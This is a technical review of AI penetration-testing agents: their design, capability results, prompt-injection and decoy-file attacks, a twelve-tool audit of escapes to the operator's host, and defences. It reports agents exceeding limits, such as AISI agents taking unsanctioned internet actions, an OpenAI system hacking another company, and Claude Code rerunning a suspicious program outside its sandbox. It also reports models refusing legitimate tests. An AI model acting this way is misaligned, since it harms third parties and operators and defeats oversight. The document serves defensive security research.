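# Reference architectures for AI penetration-testing agents: hardening principles and their limits

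## What an AI penetration-testing agent is and how it can fail

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system ordered by the system's owner. The testers try to break in and report how they did it, so the owner can fix the weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) distinguishes this from a vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated and lists weaknesses without exploiting them. A full test goes through reconnaissance (finding out which machines and services exist), scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, exploiting them, post-exploitation (seeing how far an intruder could get from the first foothold) and reporting.

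Penetration testers use the same commands as criminals, and only the owner's permission makes their work legal. They therefore get that permission in writing before they start and agree rules of engagement with the owner: which addresses and accounts they may touch and at what hours, which techniques are forbidden (such as knocking a service offline or tricking staff), what to do with any personal data they find, and whom to call when something breaks. The systems and actions that the owner has authorised make up the scope of the test. A human tester who finds a password for a machine outside the scope knows to stop and ask, but software will do this only if someone has built that behaviour in.

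An offensive-security agent is a system in which a language model plans and runs a penetration test through tools. Scanners such as Nmap and exploit frameworks such as Metasploit have long automated single tasks, and later programs computed likely attack routes from databases of known flaws. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) recounts that those programs followed rules written by experts, and a human analyst still did the thinking. A language model can read a log, a vulnerability description or the greeting a service sends, and infer what to try next. Once it can also run tools, it works in a loop, in which it observes the state of the target, plans a step, runs a tool, reads the result and repeats.

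### The loop and the machines that run it

PentestGPT, one of the best-known tools, has two versions, and the newer one removes the person from this loop. The older version uses three model sessions. One keeps the overall plan as a tree of tasks, another turns the next task into commands, and the last condenses the output. A person runs each command and returns the result. In the newer version, a "Supervisor" model picks one task and an "Executor" model carries it out with tools. An ordinary program between them, with no model in it, checks the plan, hands out the task and controls what enters the record.

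*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on three public practice machines. The older version, on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, finished one machine and about half the subtasks on the other two. The newer version, on Claude Opus 4.8, finished all three. Model, software and degree of autonomy all changed at once, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Published walkthroughs exist for all three machines and may well be in the training data.

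Most of these tools have the same underlying parts. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studies twelve open-source tools and describes them in terms of an orchestrator, a worker and a front end. A single port scan passes through all three.

Suppose the operator, the person or organisation running the agent, wants to know which services a web server exposes. The operator enters the server's address and the aim of the test in the front end, a command line or web page. The front end passes them to the orchestrator, the software that runs the model's loop, keeps its state and holds secrets such as the key for the model provider's service. The orchestrator sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model returns text requesting an Nmap scan of that address. The orchestrator turns the request into a shell command and passes it to the worker, the environment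 in which the agent's commands run. The worker runs the scan, the server answers, and Nmap prints a list of open ports with whatever name and version each service announced. The orchestrator adds this output to the model's context, and the model picks the next step.

The model only produces a line of text, and other software acts on it, so ordinary code can refuse any action before it runs. The output returned to the model is a greater concern, because whoever runs the server decides what its services announce. On every turn of the loop, the model therefore reads text that a stranger may have written.

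The worker is usually a container, often one that runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates, giving them their own files and their own view of the network. The orchestrator and worker both run on the operator's own computer, called the host. Because the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, it is less isolated from the host than a separate computer would be.

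Many designs divide the planning among several models. Amazon Web Services says that in its Security Agent, one component signs in to the application, scanners take a baseline, and specialised agents then each pursue one type of flaw with their own tools. Other agents and fixed programs try to reproduce each finding before it goes into the report. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath name better division of labour as the benefit of such designs. However, every message between agents is another place where bad information can enter.

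### What these agents can do in late 2026

Open-source tools in use include PentestGPT, CAI, PentAGI and Strix. XBOW and AWS sell commercial agents. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* that Picus Security launched its own in November 2026, with a user-defined scope, limits on destructive actions and a kill switch.

The strongest recent evidence on capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra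 succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An earlier outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the older of the two models did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI's result supersedes that finding, at least for well-built networks that nobody is defending in real time.

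Academic results look weaker. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found agents competent at single stages but unreliable across a whole attack. On one benchmark, PentestEval, the end-to-end success rate was 31%. A research system called Incalmo did far better, reaching its goal in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best competing system did so in 3. The studies date from 2025 and 2026, so few can have used the newest models.

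Vendors' own scores also need careful reading. AWS reports that its agent exploited 92.5% of the flaws in CVE Bench, a public set of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, when the agent received feedback from a grader after each step on whether it had succeeded. The figure was 80% without that feedback or the benchmark's hints, and 65% with a model whose training data ended before the benchmark came out. The higher scores came partly from memory, as the company's engineers saw the model name a published flaw before testing for it.

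An operator in late 2026 should therefore plan for an agent that can get through a well-defended network but still occasionally loses track of which machine it is on. Because the agent runs on the operator's own machine, a confused agent could use the same skills against that machine.

### An attacker who controls only the target

Security designers start by specifying what the adversary can do. Pasquini and colleagues assume an adversary who controls only the target and does not know who the operator is or which agent will attack. The adversary can change the target's files, services and replies at will, but must then wait for the agent to read them. The researchers work at the security company Cracken and published a deception tool for defenders alongside their study.

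The adversary's main target is the host, because code running there can reach whatever the operator can reach. Without reaching the host, the adversary can still steal secrets, such as the key to the model provider's account, or take over the agent and use its tools and computing power against other people. The researchers found a way to the host in ten of the twelve tools, even though they switched on the strongest optional protections, changed default passwords and assumed that operators reset the workers after each test.

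Pasquini and colleagues point to cyber conflict as one setting where a target might be hostile, because the side under attack strikes back through the attacker's tools. A more ordinary case is a company that orders a test of a server without knowing that a criminal already controls it.

The best-known way to exploit this position is prompt injection, which means placing text in data the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The simplest example is a web page that contains an order addressed to the agent. An adversary can also attack without instructions, by arranging the target so that an ordinary next step for a tester serves the adversary. In either case the result is a manipulated agent, meaning one that its target has led to act against its operator's interests.

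Rahul Dev T Y and Nath also consider stronger adversaries, including people who can poison a model's training data and people who plant malicious plugins. They judge the most realistic adversary to be one who shapes what the agent reads during a run, because the target is itself an untrusted source of information. Pasquini and colleagues start with this adversary for the same reason. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath's survey leaves out attacks on the operating system beyond the agent's execution environment, but the adversary in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* aims to reach that system, so together the two works cover the path from the misleading text to the operator's machine.

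### Three causes of harm and one containment

Manipulation by the target is only one way for an agent to do damage. The others need no adversary.

The reviewers in San Bernardino repeatedly found the same unintentional mistakes in agents. Agents act on outdated information, record a password or network route under the wrong machine, and treat plausible output as proof that an action worked. These errors then spread to other tools and cooperating agents. In a penetration test, a password recorded under the wrong machine can lead to a login attempt on a system whose owner never agreed to any test. The reviewers advise against having the same model carry out an action and judge whether it succeeded.

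A model can also understand its task but exceed the permitted limits while pursuing it. This worry was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when agents under test at AISI took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that a system under security testing had hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). AISI attributes its agents' behaviour to persistence in trying to solve the exercise. Training may strengthen this tendency. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) traces a shift across 81 papers from agents that imitate expert demonstrations to agents that learn from rewards a program can check. A reward for reaching the goal does not reflect whether the owner permitted the agent's actions unless the designers build that in.

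These causes need different fixes. Filtering injected text does not help an agent that has confused two machines, and better record-keeping does not stop one that has decided to bypass a restriction. Containment limits what the worker can do, whatever the cause. For example, a gateway outside the worker can control all egress (traffic leaving the worker) and drop every packet addressed to a machine outside the scope, whether the packet resulted from a hostile web page, a mix-up or a plan to get around a restriction. Least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the rights its task needs, also works regardless of cause, since a worker that never held the provider's key cannot leak it.

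Pasquini and colleagues turn this into a design principle. They assume that the model will behave arbitrarily and maliciously, and ask how much damage it could do. They argue that a system that stays contained under deliberate attack is also robust against accidents, because an adversary could deliberately cause anything that an accident could. AISI reached much the same view from its own incident and now holds that containment should work whether or not the model tests it.

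The argument is sound for harm outside the boundary, but it doesn't cover harm inside it. An agent can wipe a customer's database on a server it is authorized to attack, or report a flaw that doesn't exist, without breaking any network rule. The protection also depends on where the operator sets the boundary. None of AISI's agents broke out of their isolated machines, and none needed to, because the testers had deliberately left internet access open.

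### Why a chat assistant's safeguards do not carry over

Developers protect ordinary chat assistants by training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers that screen the user's messages and the model's replies. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath use the word "guardrail" for any check meant to block unwanted inputs or actions. They argue that guardrails like these rest on four assumptions: a person supervises, the conversation consists of single exchanges, the input comes from a trusted channel, and the output is only text.

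An offensive-security agent breaks all four. It can work for hours with nobody reading along. Most of its input comes from the system it is attacking. Its output is run as a command, so no reader can catch a wrong answer before it takes effect. And a filter that checks one step at a time fails over a long campaign, because a series of tool calls can do harm even when each call looks innocent.

The survey describes another difficulty, "policy proximity", in which an authorised command and an unauthorised one may differ by a single digit in an address. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous text will detect an exploit in both. Whether a command is authorised depends on the agreement with the target's owner, which does not appear in the command. A stricter filter does not help, because it blocks the legitimate test too.

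Professional users therefore often arrange for weaker filters. Lovelace and colleagues lost some early trials to the model provider's restrictions until they obtained approved access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and AISI tested on Zero Energy with the safeguards disabled. An operator with this kind of access cannot count on the protections in the model's public version.

Rahul Dev T Y and Nath reviewed the published designs of twenty agent frameworks, nine single-agent and eleven multi-agent, and noted the main weakness at each layer. At the layer where text turns into action, they listed the same weakness for all twenty, which was ambiguity about what a generated command means before it runs. All eleven multi-agent designs also lacked a check on whether one agent should trust another. The survey rates exposure to attacks through tools and execution as high for ten of the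 eleven multi-agent designs and three of the nine single-agent ones.

These ratings deserve moderate weight. The two researchers worked from publications and did not attack any of the frameworks, and a design can be rated "high" simply because its authors did not report a protection. An entry that is identical for all twenty frameworks does not help in choosing between them. Some entries are also out of date. The survey lists PentestGPT as having a person approve its commands, but the current version does not.

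## How a hostile target can manipulate the agent

A language model receives its whole input, including the operator's instructions, its own earlier steps and the latest scan output, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). At each layer, the model recomputes a token's internal representation as a weighted mix of other tokens, with weights that depend on learned similarities between them. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) point out in *Cybersecurity AI* that nothing in this calculation separates trusted tokens from untrusted ones. Labels such as "system" or "tool output" are also tokens. Training can teach a model to respect these labels, but no mechanism forces it to.

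Older software had a similar problem and has largely contained it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives two examples. An operating system can prevent any region of memory from being both writable and executable, so data supplied by an attacker does not run as code. A database can receive the text of a query separately from the user's values, so a value cannot become part of the command. Language models have no equivalent, so developers approximate one by putting markers around untrusted text and training the model to ignore instructions between them. Persistent attackers have repeatedly bypassed such measures, and the paper conjectures that they always will.

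Penetration testing makes the problem worse. An email assistant loses fairly little if it ignores every program that arrives by email. A penetration tester looks for forgotten scripts, files that don't belong and passwords left in logs, and often has to open or run the scripts and files to learn what they do. The agent can't do this job if it avoids everything suspicious, but if it follows every lead, anyone who plants leads can steer it.

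### Planted instructions

In an early test of this in August 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attacked CAI, a penetration-testing tool developed by Mayoral-Vilches's employer, Alias Robotics. They wrote 14 variants of an injected instruction, which differed mainly in how they disguised the attacker's command, and served them to the agent from a web server. They tried each variant ten times. The paper's headline success rate is 100% because every variant worked at least once, but 128 of the 140 individual attempts succeeded (91.4%), in about 20 seconds on average. The most direct variants worked every time, while the weakest worked 7 times out of 10.

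In the run that the researchers trace step by step, the agent reported the planted text as a vulnerability it had found, then investigated it as a tester would, which led it to the attacker's command. The researchers stopped the run before the command executed. CAI had wrapped the server's reply in a marker with an instruction to treat it as data, but this didn't help. The researchers guess that the model took the marker as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

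They then built a defence in four layers:

- a container around the agent's commands
- a check that searches web responses for known injection patterns and labels the rest as data
- a block on writing scripts with certain suspicious contents
- checks on the model's input and its outgoing commands, some of which use a second model

With this defence on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The paper's summary reports a delay of under 12 milliseconds and a false-alarm rate of under 0.1%, but the results section reports a mean delay of 12.3 milliseconds and includes no measurements to support the false-alarm rate.

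The 0% result comes from testing one tool against attacks that the same researchers had written. At least one filter searches for wording that appears in those attacks, and nobody tried to adapt an attack to the finished defence. Since CAI's code is public, a real adversary could read the filters before attacking. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile, because any new model capability may create a way to bypass it.

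### Deception without instructions

According to Pasquini and colleagues, planted instructions had become mostly ineffective by mid-2026 because modern models reliably recognise them. Their experiment therefore used three decoy servers without planted instructions. Each server offered a file that a tester would have good reason to download and run, and running it gave the researchers control of the worker.

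The experiment combined the three decoys with ten tools and six models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Each run used two fresh containers, one for the decoy and one for the agent. The agent was told to carry out a full penetration test and had up to 70 turns. A marker file in the agent's container showed whether the hostile file had run.

Agents ran the file in 176 of 180 cases (97.8%). In the other four, three with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.5, the model refused to start the test.

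The agents had guardrails and instructions stating that the environment was untrusted, and they inspected the file before running it. The attack succeeded because the model misjudged whether the file was safe. There were no injected instructions for a filter to find. The four refusals don't point to a usable defence either, since they stopped the legitimate test along with the attack.

The experiment has several limits. For these runs, the researchers copied each tool's standing instructions and main tool interfaces into a shared test framework, so a check elsewhere in the real product may be missing. They left out two of the twelve tools because they couldn't reproduce them faithfully. Each combination ran only once, so the results show how widely the deception works but not how reliably it works on any one combination. The researchers chose this type of decoy because it had proved dependable,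 and their employer, Cracken, has a commercial interest in the subject. The 97.8% is therefore a poor estimate of what an average hostile server would achieve, though it is good evidence that none of these six models can protect its operator by inspecting files.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) offers an explanation for why such deception is hard to detect. It draws on "contextual integrity", a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. On this account, a prompt injection makes a false claim about one of these, such as a forged approval, and the agent then does something that would have been appropriate if the claim were true.

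No defence can prevent both successful attacks and missed findings when the two situations look identical to the agent after every check it can make. Suppose a careless developer left a useful program on one server and an adversary planted one on another. If the agent can't tell the servers apart, it must run the program with the same probability, p, on both. It then falls for the attack with probability p and misses the genuine finding with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces one error only by increasing the other. Only additional evidence, such as a signature or an answer from the owner, can reduce both.

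Whether such a pair of situations exists depends on what the agent can verify, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that one always does. An office assistant can often ask its user whether a claimed approval is real. A penetration-testing agent can verify less, because nearly all its evidence comes from a machine that the adversary may control.

Their experiments used email assistants. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison is a little harsh, since a classifier that reads only the email has no information about what the user authorised, but any filter placed in front of a penetration-testing agent has the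 same limitation.

In another experiment, an attacking model rewrote its emails in response to feedback, with up to three series of 15 attempts. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, up from 0.67% with the original emails. The best of the rewritten emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. This transfer between models matters because the owner of a hostile target doesn't know which model the agent will use.

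### How often models give in

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the largest test of ordinary injection, a public competition. Gray Swan AI ran it on its own platform, with support from the UK's AISI and from several companies whose models were tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. An operator who reads only the agent's report could miss such an attack.

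The attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to trigger, but they had only one turn to influence the agent. Most models ran without extended reasoning, which makes the results hard to apply to agents that use it. On Kimi K2, which the researchers tested both ways, reasoning lowered the success rate of a set of proven attacks from 35% to 30%.

A penetration-testing agent can easily read hundreds of outputs from one hostile machine, so a low success rate per attack attempt can still mean a high risk over a whole test. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. This is only an illustration,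 because real attempts are not independent.

In the competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas those that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who can't know which model the agent uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one. Using small open models to automate attack development is less of a threat so far. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that injections optimised this way did not transfer to GPT-5.

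*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark closest to a penetration tester's working conditions. Its agents work in a container and issue one shell command per turn, and the injected text sits in the files, settings and terminal output they read. Across 19 models and 26,220 undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. They succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, which often completed the user's task as well, and 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4. The lowest figure, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, reflects a spending cap that cut its runs short. Agents working on security tasks were no more resistant than others.

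These rates depend heavily on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of that drop may come from repetition alone, since many attacks in the competition also failed when the organisers retried them on the same model. The true rates may also be higher than the published ones, because the model that judged the runs missed 24 of 60 compromises that human reviewers had found in a checking sample.

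Pasquini and colleagues' study used the newest models of any of these tests, but none of the tests included the GPT-6 models that solved AISI's hardest network.

### Fixing the plan before reading the target

Another family of designs keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. A leading example is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) explains and extends. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes the complete plan as a short program. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes that text to a separate, quarantined model, which returns a value such as a name or a number but cannot change the program.

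This guarantees that the target can't add a step to the plan, but the returned values may still be false, so CaMeL also restricts which data can go to which tools.

Some penetration-testing work fits this design well. An operator who wants a list of a server's services and their known flaws can have the plan written in advance: run the scan, extract each name and version, look up the known flaws, and fill in a table. A hostile server could lie about its version, but it couldn't make the agent attack another machine.

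An agent told to "find a way in" can't plan every step in advance, because the right move after a scan depends on what the scan shows. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a coding agent repairing failing tests, where each repair changes the next error message. But if the agent may revise its plan after reading output, whoever controls that output can influence the plan.

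Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *AgentDyn*. They found that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark where CaMeL had done well, require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 new tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such a change. The new tasks also contain legitimate third-party instructions that the agent must follow, such as a request to log in first. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan became much less useful. Two injection filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, did even worse and let the agent complete almost nothing, because they blocked helpful instructions along with harmful ones. The comparison used GPT-4o, now an old model, and a stronger planner might lose less performance.

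Foerster and colleagues have the best evidence that a plan fixed in advance can work in a changing environment, though with a substantial loss of performance. They applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click changes what comes next. Their planner writes a branch for every situation it can predict, and the quarantined model identifies which situation has arisen. The plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, against 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never runs. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It remains vulnerable to what they call branch steering, in which an adversary fakes a situation to make the program take the branch the adversary wants.

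In penetration testing, this argument seems to hold for reconnaissance and scanning but not for exploiting an unfamiliar application. Reconnaissance and scanning are similar to desktop work, where a planner can list recurring surprises, such as cookie banners, in advance. A plan for exploitation would also need very general branches, such as one for running a useful program found on the server. With that branch in place, the decoys that fooled Pasquini and colleagues' agents would probably still work, because the approved plan would already allow the agent to run the hostile file.

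Nguyen and colleagues tried a related idea on shell commands. They derived rules from the user's request, froze them before the agent read anything else, and blocked commands that broke them. Across five models, the change in attack success rate ranged from −3.5 to +4.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. They ported only CaMeL's central principle, not the whole system, and don't claim that the result applies to other versions. Still, their setting resembles that of a penetration tester's worker more than AgentDojo does. Because a shell command can do almost anything, it is hard to write a rule in advance that is neither too loose nor too strict.

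*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise in which one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only limited hints to another agent that holds the privileges. This gives an adversary much less room to communicate with the privileged agent, but even a short hint, such as "this program is safe to run", can be false.

### Hardening the model or assuming that it is compromised

If neither filters nor fixed plans are enough, an operator has to decide how much to rely on the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A "reference monitor", a small piece of software outside the model, checks every requested action against an explicit policy before the action happens. Pasquini and colleagues go further and design for a model that is actively malicious.

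One argument for this view is that attackers have repeatedly defeated defences built into image classifiers, and have done the same with language models without much extra effort. Small changes in input can also change a model's behaviour, whereas a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Adding a second model as a reviewer helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can target both at once.

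Explicit rules also have the advantage that tightening one never permits an action it used to block, as long as the software enforcing it works. Retraining a model can make it less safe. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found an example in Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 that Meta trained to resist injection. When the user had asked only for a summary and an email falsely claimed authority, the original model sent an unauthorised message 54.0% of the time, and Meta SecAlign did so 88.2% of the time. When the user had asked for suspicious emails to be reported, Meta SecAlign flagged 54.6% of known injections, compared with 89.8% for the original.

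The case for continued hardening rests on measured gains, including some within a single model. Nguyen and colleagues found that SecAlign training cut successful attacks on Llama 3.3 from 29.6% to 7.8%. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, telling the model to obey only the operator's bracketed instructions, with a reminder after every output, reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. With two general-purpose safety classifiers, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, attack success on the same tasks remained about 44%. The seventeen-fold gap between the best and worst models in the competition suggests that developers' training choices also matter a great deal.

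The opposite results for SecAlign are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues planted text that looks like an instruction, which SecAlign trains a model to ignore. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether the model understood what its user had permitted, which the training seems not to have taught. They propose new training on pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user allowed, and a separate layer that checks claims against reliable records.

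They also found that stating a limit explicitly helps. When one message combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one, GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised part in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Adding an explicit instruction that external messages needed approval reduced the rate to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. An operator should therefore write the scope into the agent's instructions even when other software enforces it.

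Sceptics of containment argue that a capable enough agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. They can point to the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents got round network restrictions through a shared software service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the service made outside requests on the agents' behalf without a proper check, so the principle of checking every action was not really being followed. That diagnosis is fair, though easier to make afterwards. The paper also acknowledges that building a boundary that checks every action is difficult, and that nobody can yet reliably translate ordinary-language instructions into formal rules. Translation is easier for penetration testers than for most, because a written scope already lists addresses and hours, but instructions such as "Do not disrupt the service" are still vague.

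The disagreement between these papers is narrower than their titles suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian want both better training and outside checks. The remaining dispute is over how far defenders can rely on a low attack success rate. Expected damage is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance of success per attempt, times the harm per success. Hardening lowers the chance of success and containment lowers the harm, but the adversary chooses the number of attempts.

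An attack success rate of 0.5% might be tolerable for an assistant that occasionally meets a malicious web page. The owner of a hostile target is in a much stronger position because they can rehearse for weeks against the same open-source tools and publicly available models before the agent arrives. Hardening is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and stops the cruder attacks. But as long as every agent that starts a test can end up running the hostile file, the operator's safety depends mostly on what that file can reach once it runs.

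## Separating the component that decides from the one that executes

Pasquini and colleagues audited twelve tools and found that in most of them, a hostile file running in the worker could reach the model provider's key, records of earlier tests and the operator's machine. Their June 2026 paper proposes a reference architecture that separates the software that decides what to do from the software that does it, and lets very little pass between them.

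### The reference layout

Pasquini and colleagues plan for a malicious model, so in their layout the operator treats the worker as hostile from the first command, puts nothing worth stealing in it and discards it after each test.

| Component | What it may do | Whose input it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Run any command inside its own container, with no secrets, no extra system rights and no direct route to the internet | Not applicable, since the whole worker counts as hostile |
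| Privileged worker | Run one kind of tool, such as a port scanner, with the extra rights that tool needs | Requests that use a short list of permitted options |
| Orchestrator | Run the model's loop, hold keys and records, send commands | The operator, but not the worker's output or the model's requests |
| Egress proxy | Forward or drop traffic from both kinds of worker | The scope policy stored in the orchestrator |
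| Front end | Show results and pass on instructions | An operator who has signed in |

Privileged workers exist because a few tools need more than an ordinary container allows. The port scanner Nmap, for example, has to build unusual network packets for some of its functions. In the layout, Nmap runs in its own container, where the model can choose a target and common settings but can't run other commands. The interface leaves out Nmap's scripting option, because a script is a program and would run with the extra rights. This is a problem for agents that rely on those scripts. RedAmon, one of the audited tools, uses Nmap's vulnerability scripts in its standard reconnaissance. An operator could run many of these scripts in the ordinary worker instead.

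Only the operator can change the scope policy. The model may suggest a change, but a person has to approve it. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli's slides from an earlier stage of the audit, shows what can happen when the model controls a restriction like this. The coding agent Claude Code ran a suspicious program in a sandbox and met what looked like a technical error but was part of the deception. It then decided to run the program again outside the sandbox.

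The principles behind the layout are old. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces least privilege to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, along with "complete mediation", the rule that a system must check every access and not just the first. It applies both to personal assistants in a design called AgentSandbox. One long-lived agent keeps the user's profile, and a new agent handles each task with only the data it needs, then disappears. The agent that deals with outsiders therefore runs in a separate model session from the one that holds the profile. Pasquini and colleagues don't require this separation. In their layout, the model that plans the test may also read hostile output, and the protection comes from limiting what that model can do.

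*RedTeamLLM* (2025), an earlier blueprint for offensive agents, was designed to make them more capable. In its tests, a reasoning step reduced the number of tool calls and improved the agent's offensive performance, each in 80% of cases.

### An audit of twelve tools

The layout grew out of the failures that Pasquini and colleagues found in existing tools. They chose popular open-source agents designed to work without a person, from DarkMoon, with 379 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, to Strix, with almost 26,000. They installed a fixed version of each, with its optional protections on, and looked for ways to advance from the worker. They divide an attack into five stages, in which the adversary has to:

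1. get code running on the worker by deceiving the agent
2. move to a component with more rights, usually the orchestrator
3. gain persistence by changing something that survives a reset of the worker
4. escape from the container to the host
5. take control of the operator's machine and continue as in any other intrusion.

Some designs let the adversary skip stages. METATRON, nebula and xalgorix run commands directly on the host, so an adversary who reaches the worker has already reached the operator's machine.

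| Tool | Has guardrails | Secrets within reach | Control after a reset | Access to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Yes | All | Yes | Full |
| PentestAgent | Yes | All | Yes | Full |
| DarkMoon | Yes | All | Yes | Full |
| AIRecon | Yes | All | Yes | Full |
| PentAGI | No | All | Yes | Full |
| METATRON | Yes | All | Yes | Full (no sandbox) |
| xalgorix | Yes | All | Yes | Full (no sandbox) |
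| nebula | No | All | Yes | Full (no sandbox) |
| PentestGPT | No | Provider keys | Yes | Unclear |
| RedAmon | Yes | Provider keys and more | Yes | Host's network only |
| Artemis | No | Provider keys | Only by influencing the model | None found |
| Strix | No | None found | None found | None found |

An attacker could reach secrets in eleven tools, gain lasting control in ten and get some form of access to the host in ten. "None found" means the researchers found no reliable attack, though one may still exist.

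The paper reports in its text that eight tools allowed full control of the host, but its summary table marks nine. The extra one seems to be PentestGPT. Eight is better supported, because an appendix describes full escapes from five tools and three others had no sandbox. The appendix describes no escape from PentestGPT, and the summary table lists only the provider's keys as exposed there, although full control of a host normally exposes everything on it. RedAmon and PentestGPT would then be the remaining two of the ten tools, both partial cases.

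Seven tools had guardrails, but these guardrails did not stop an attacker from using the worker against arbitrary outside systems. Four tools had lists of forbidden commands, two had lists of permitted programs, and two checked the scope. One also tried to decode disguised commands, and another looked for prompt injection. All seven enforced these checks in the orchestrator, where they applied only to the model's requests. Once an attacker has code running in the worker, that code can act without a request from the model, so the checks would miss it even with better lists.

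The audit warrants some caution because the researchers work for a vendor and no independent team has published a repeat of it. The paper also says that none of the tools involves human approval, but its own feature list marks approval as optional in RedAmon, and RedAmon advertises configurable approval gates. A person reviewing each step might have stopped RedAmon's agent from running a hostile file, but the review would not have restrained code that was already running.

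### Separating environments, networks and files

Pasquini and colleagues separate the worker from the orchestrator by operating environment, network, file system and application interface. The audit includes an example of each separation failing, usually because of something that made the tool easier to install or develop.

A separate operating environment means that commands run in a container or virtual machine that contains no part of the orchestrator. Without this separation, an attacker on the worker can read the orchestrator's keys and records. Many of the audited tools still put the orchestrator and the worker in one container, which is simpler to build and install because the developers don't need to design a connection between them.

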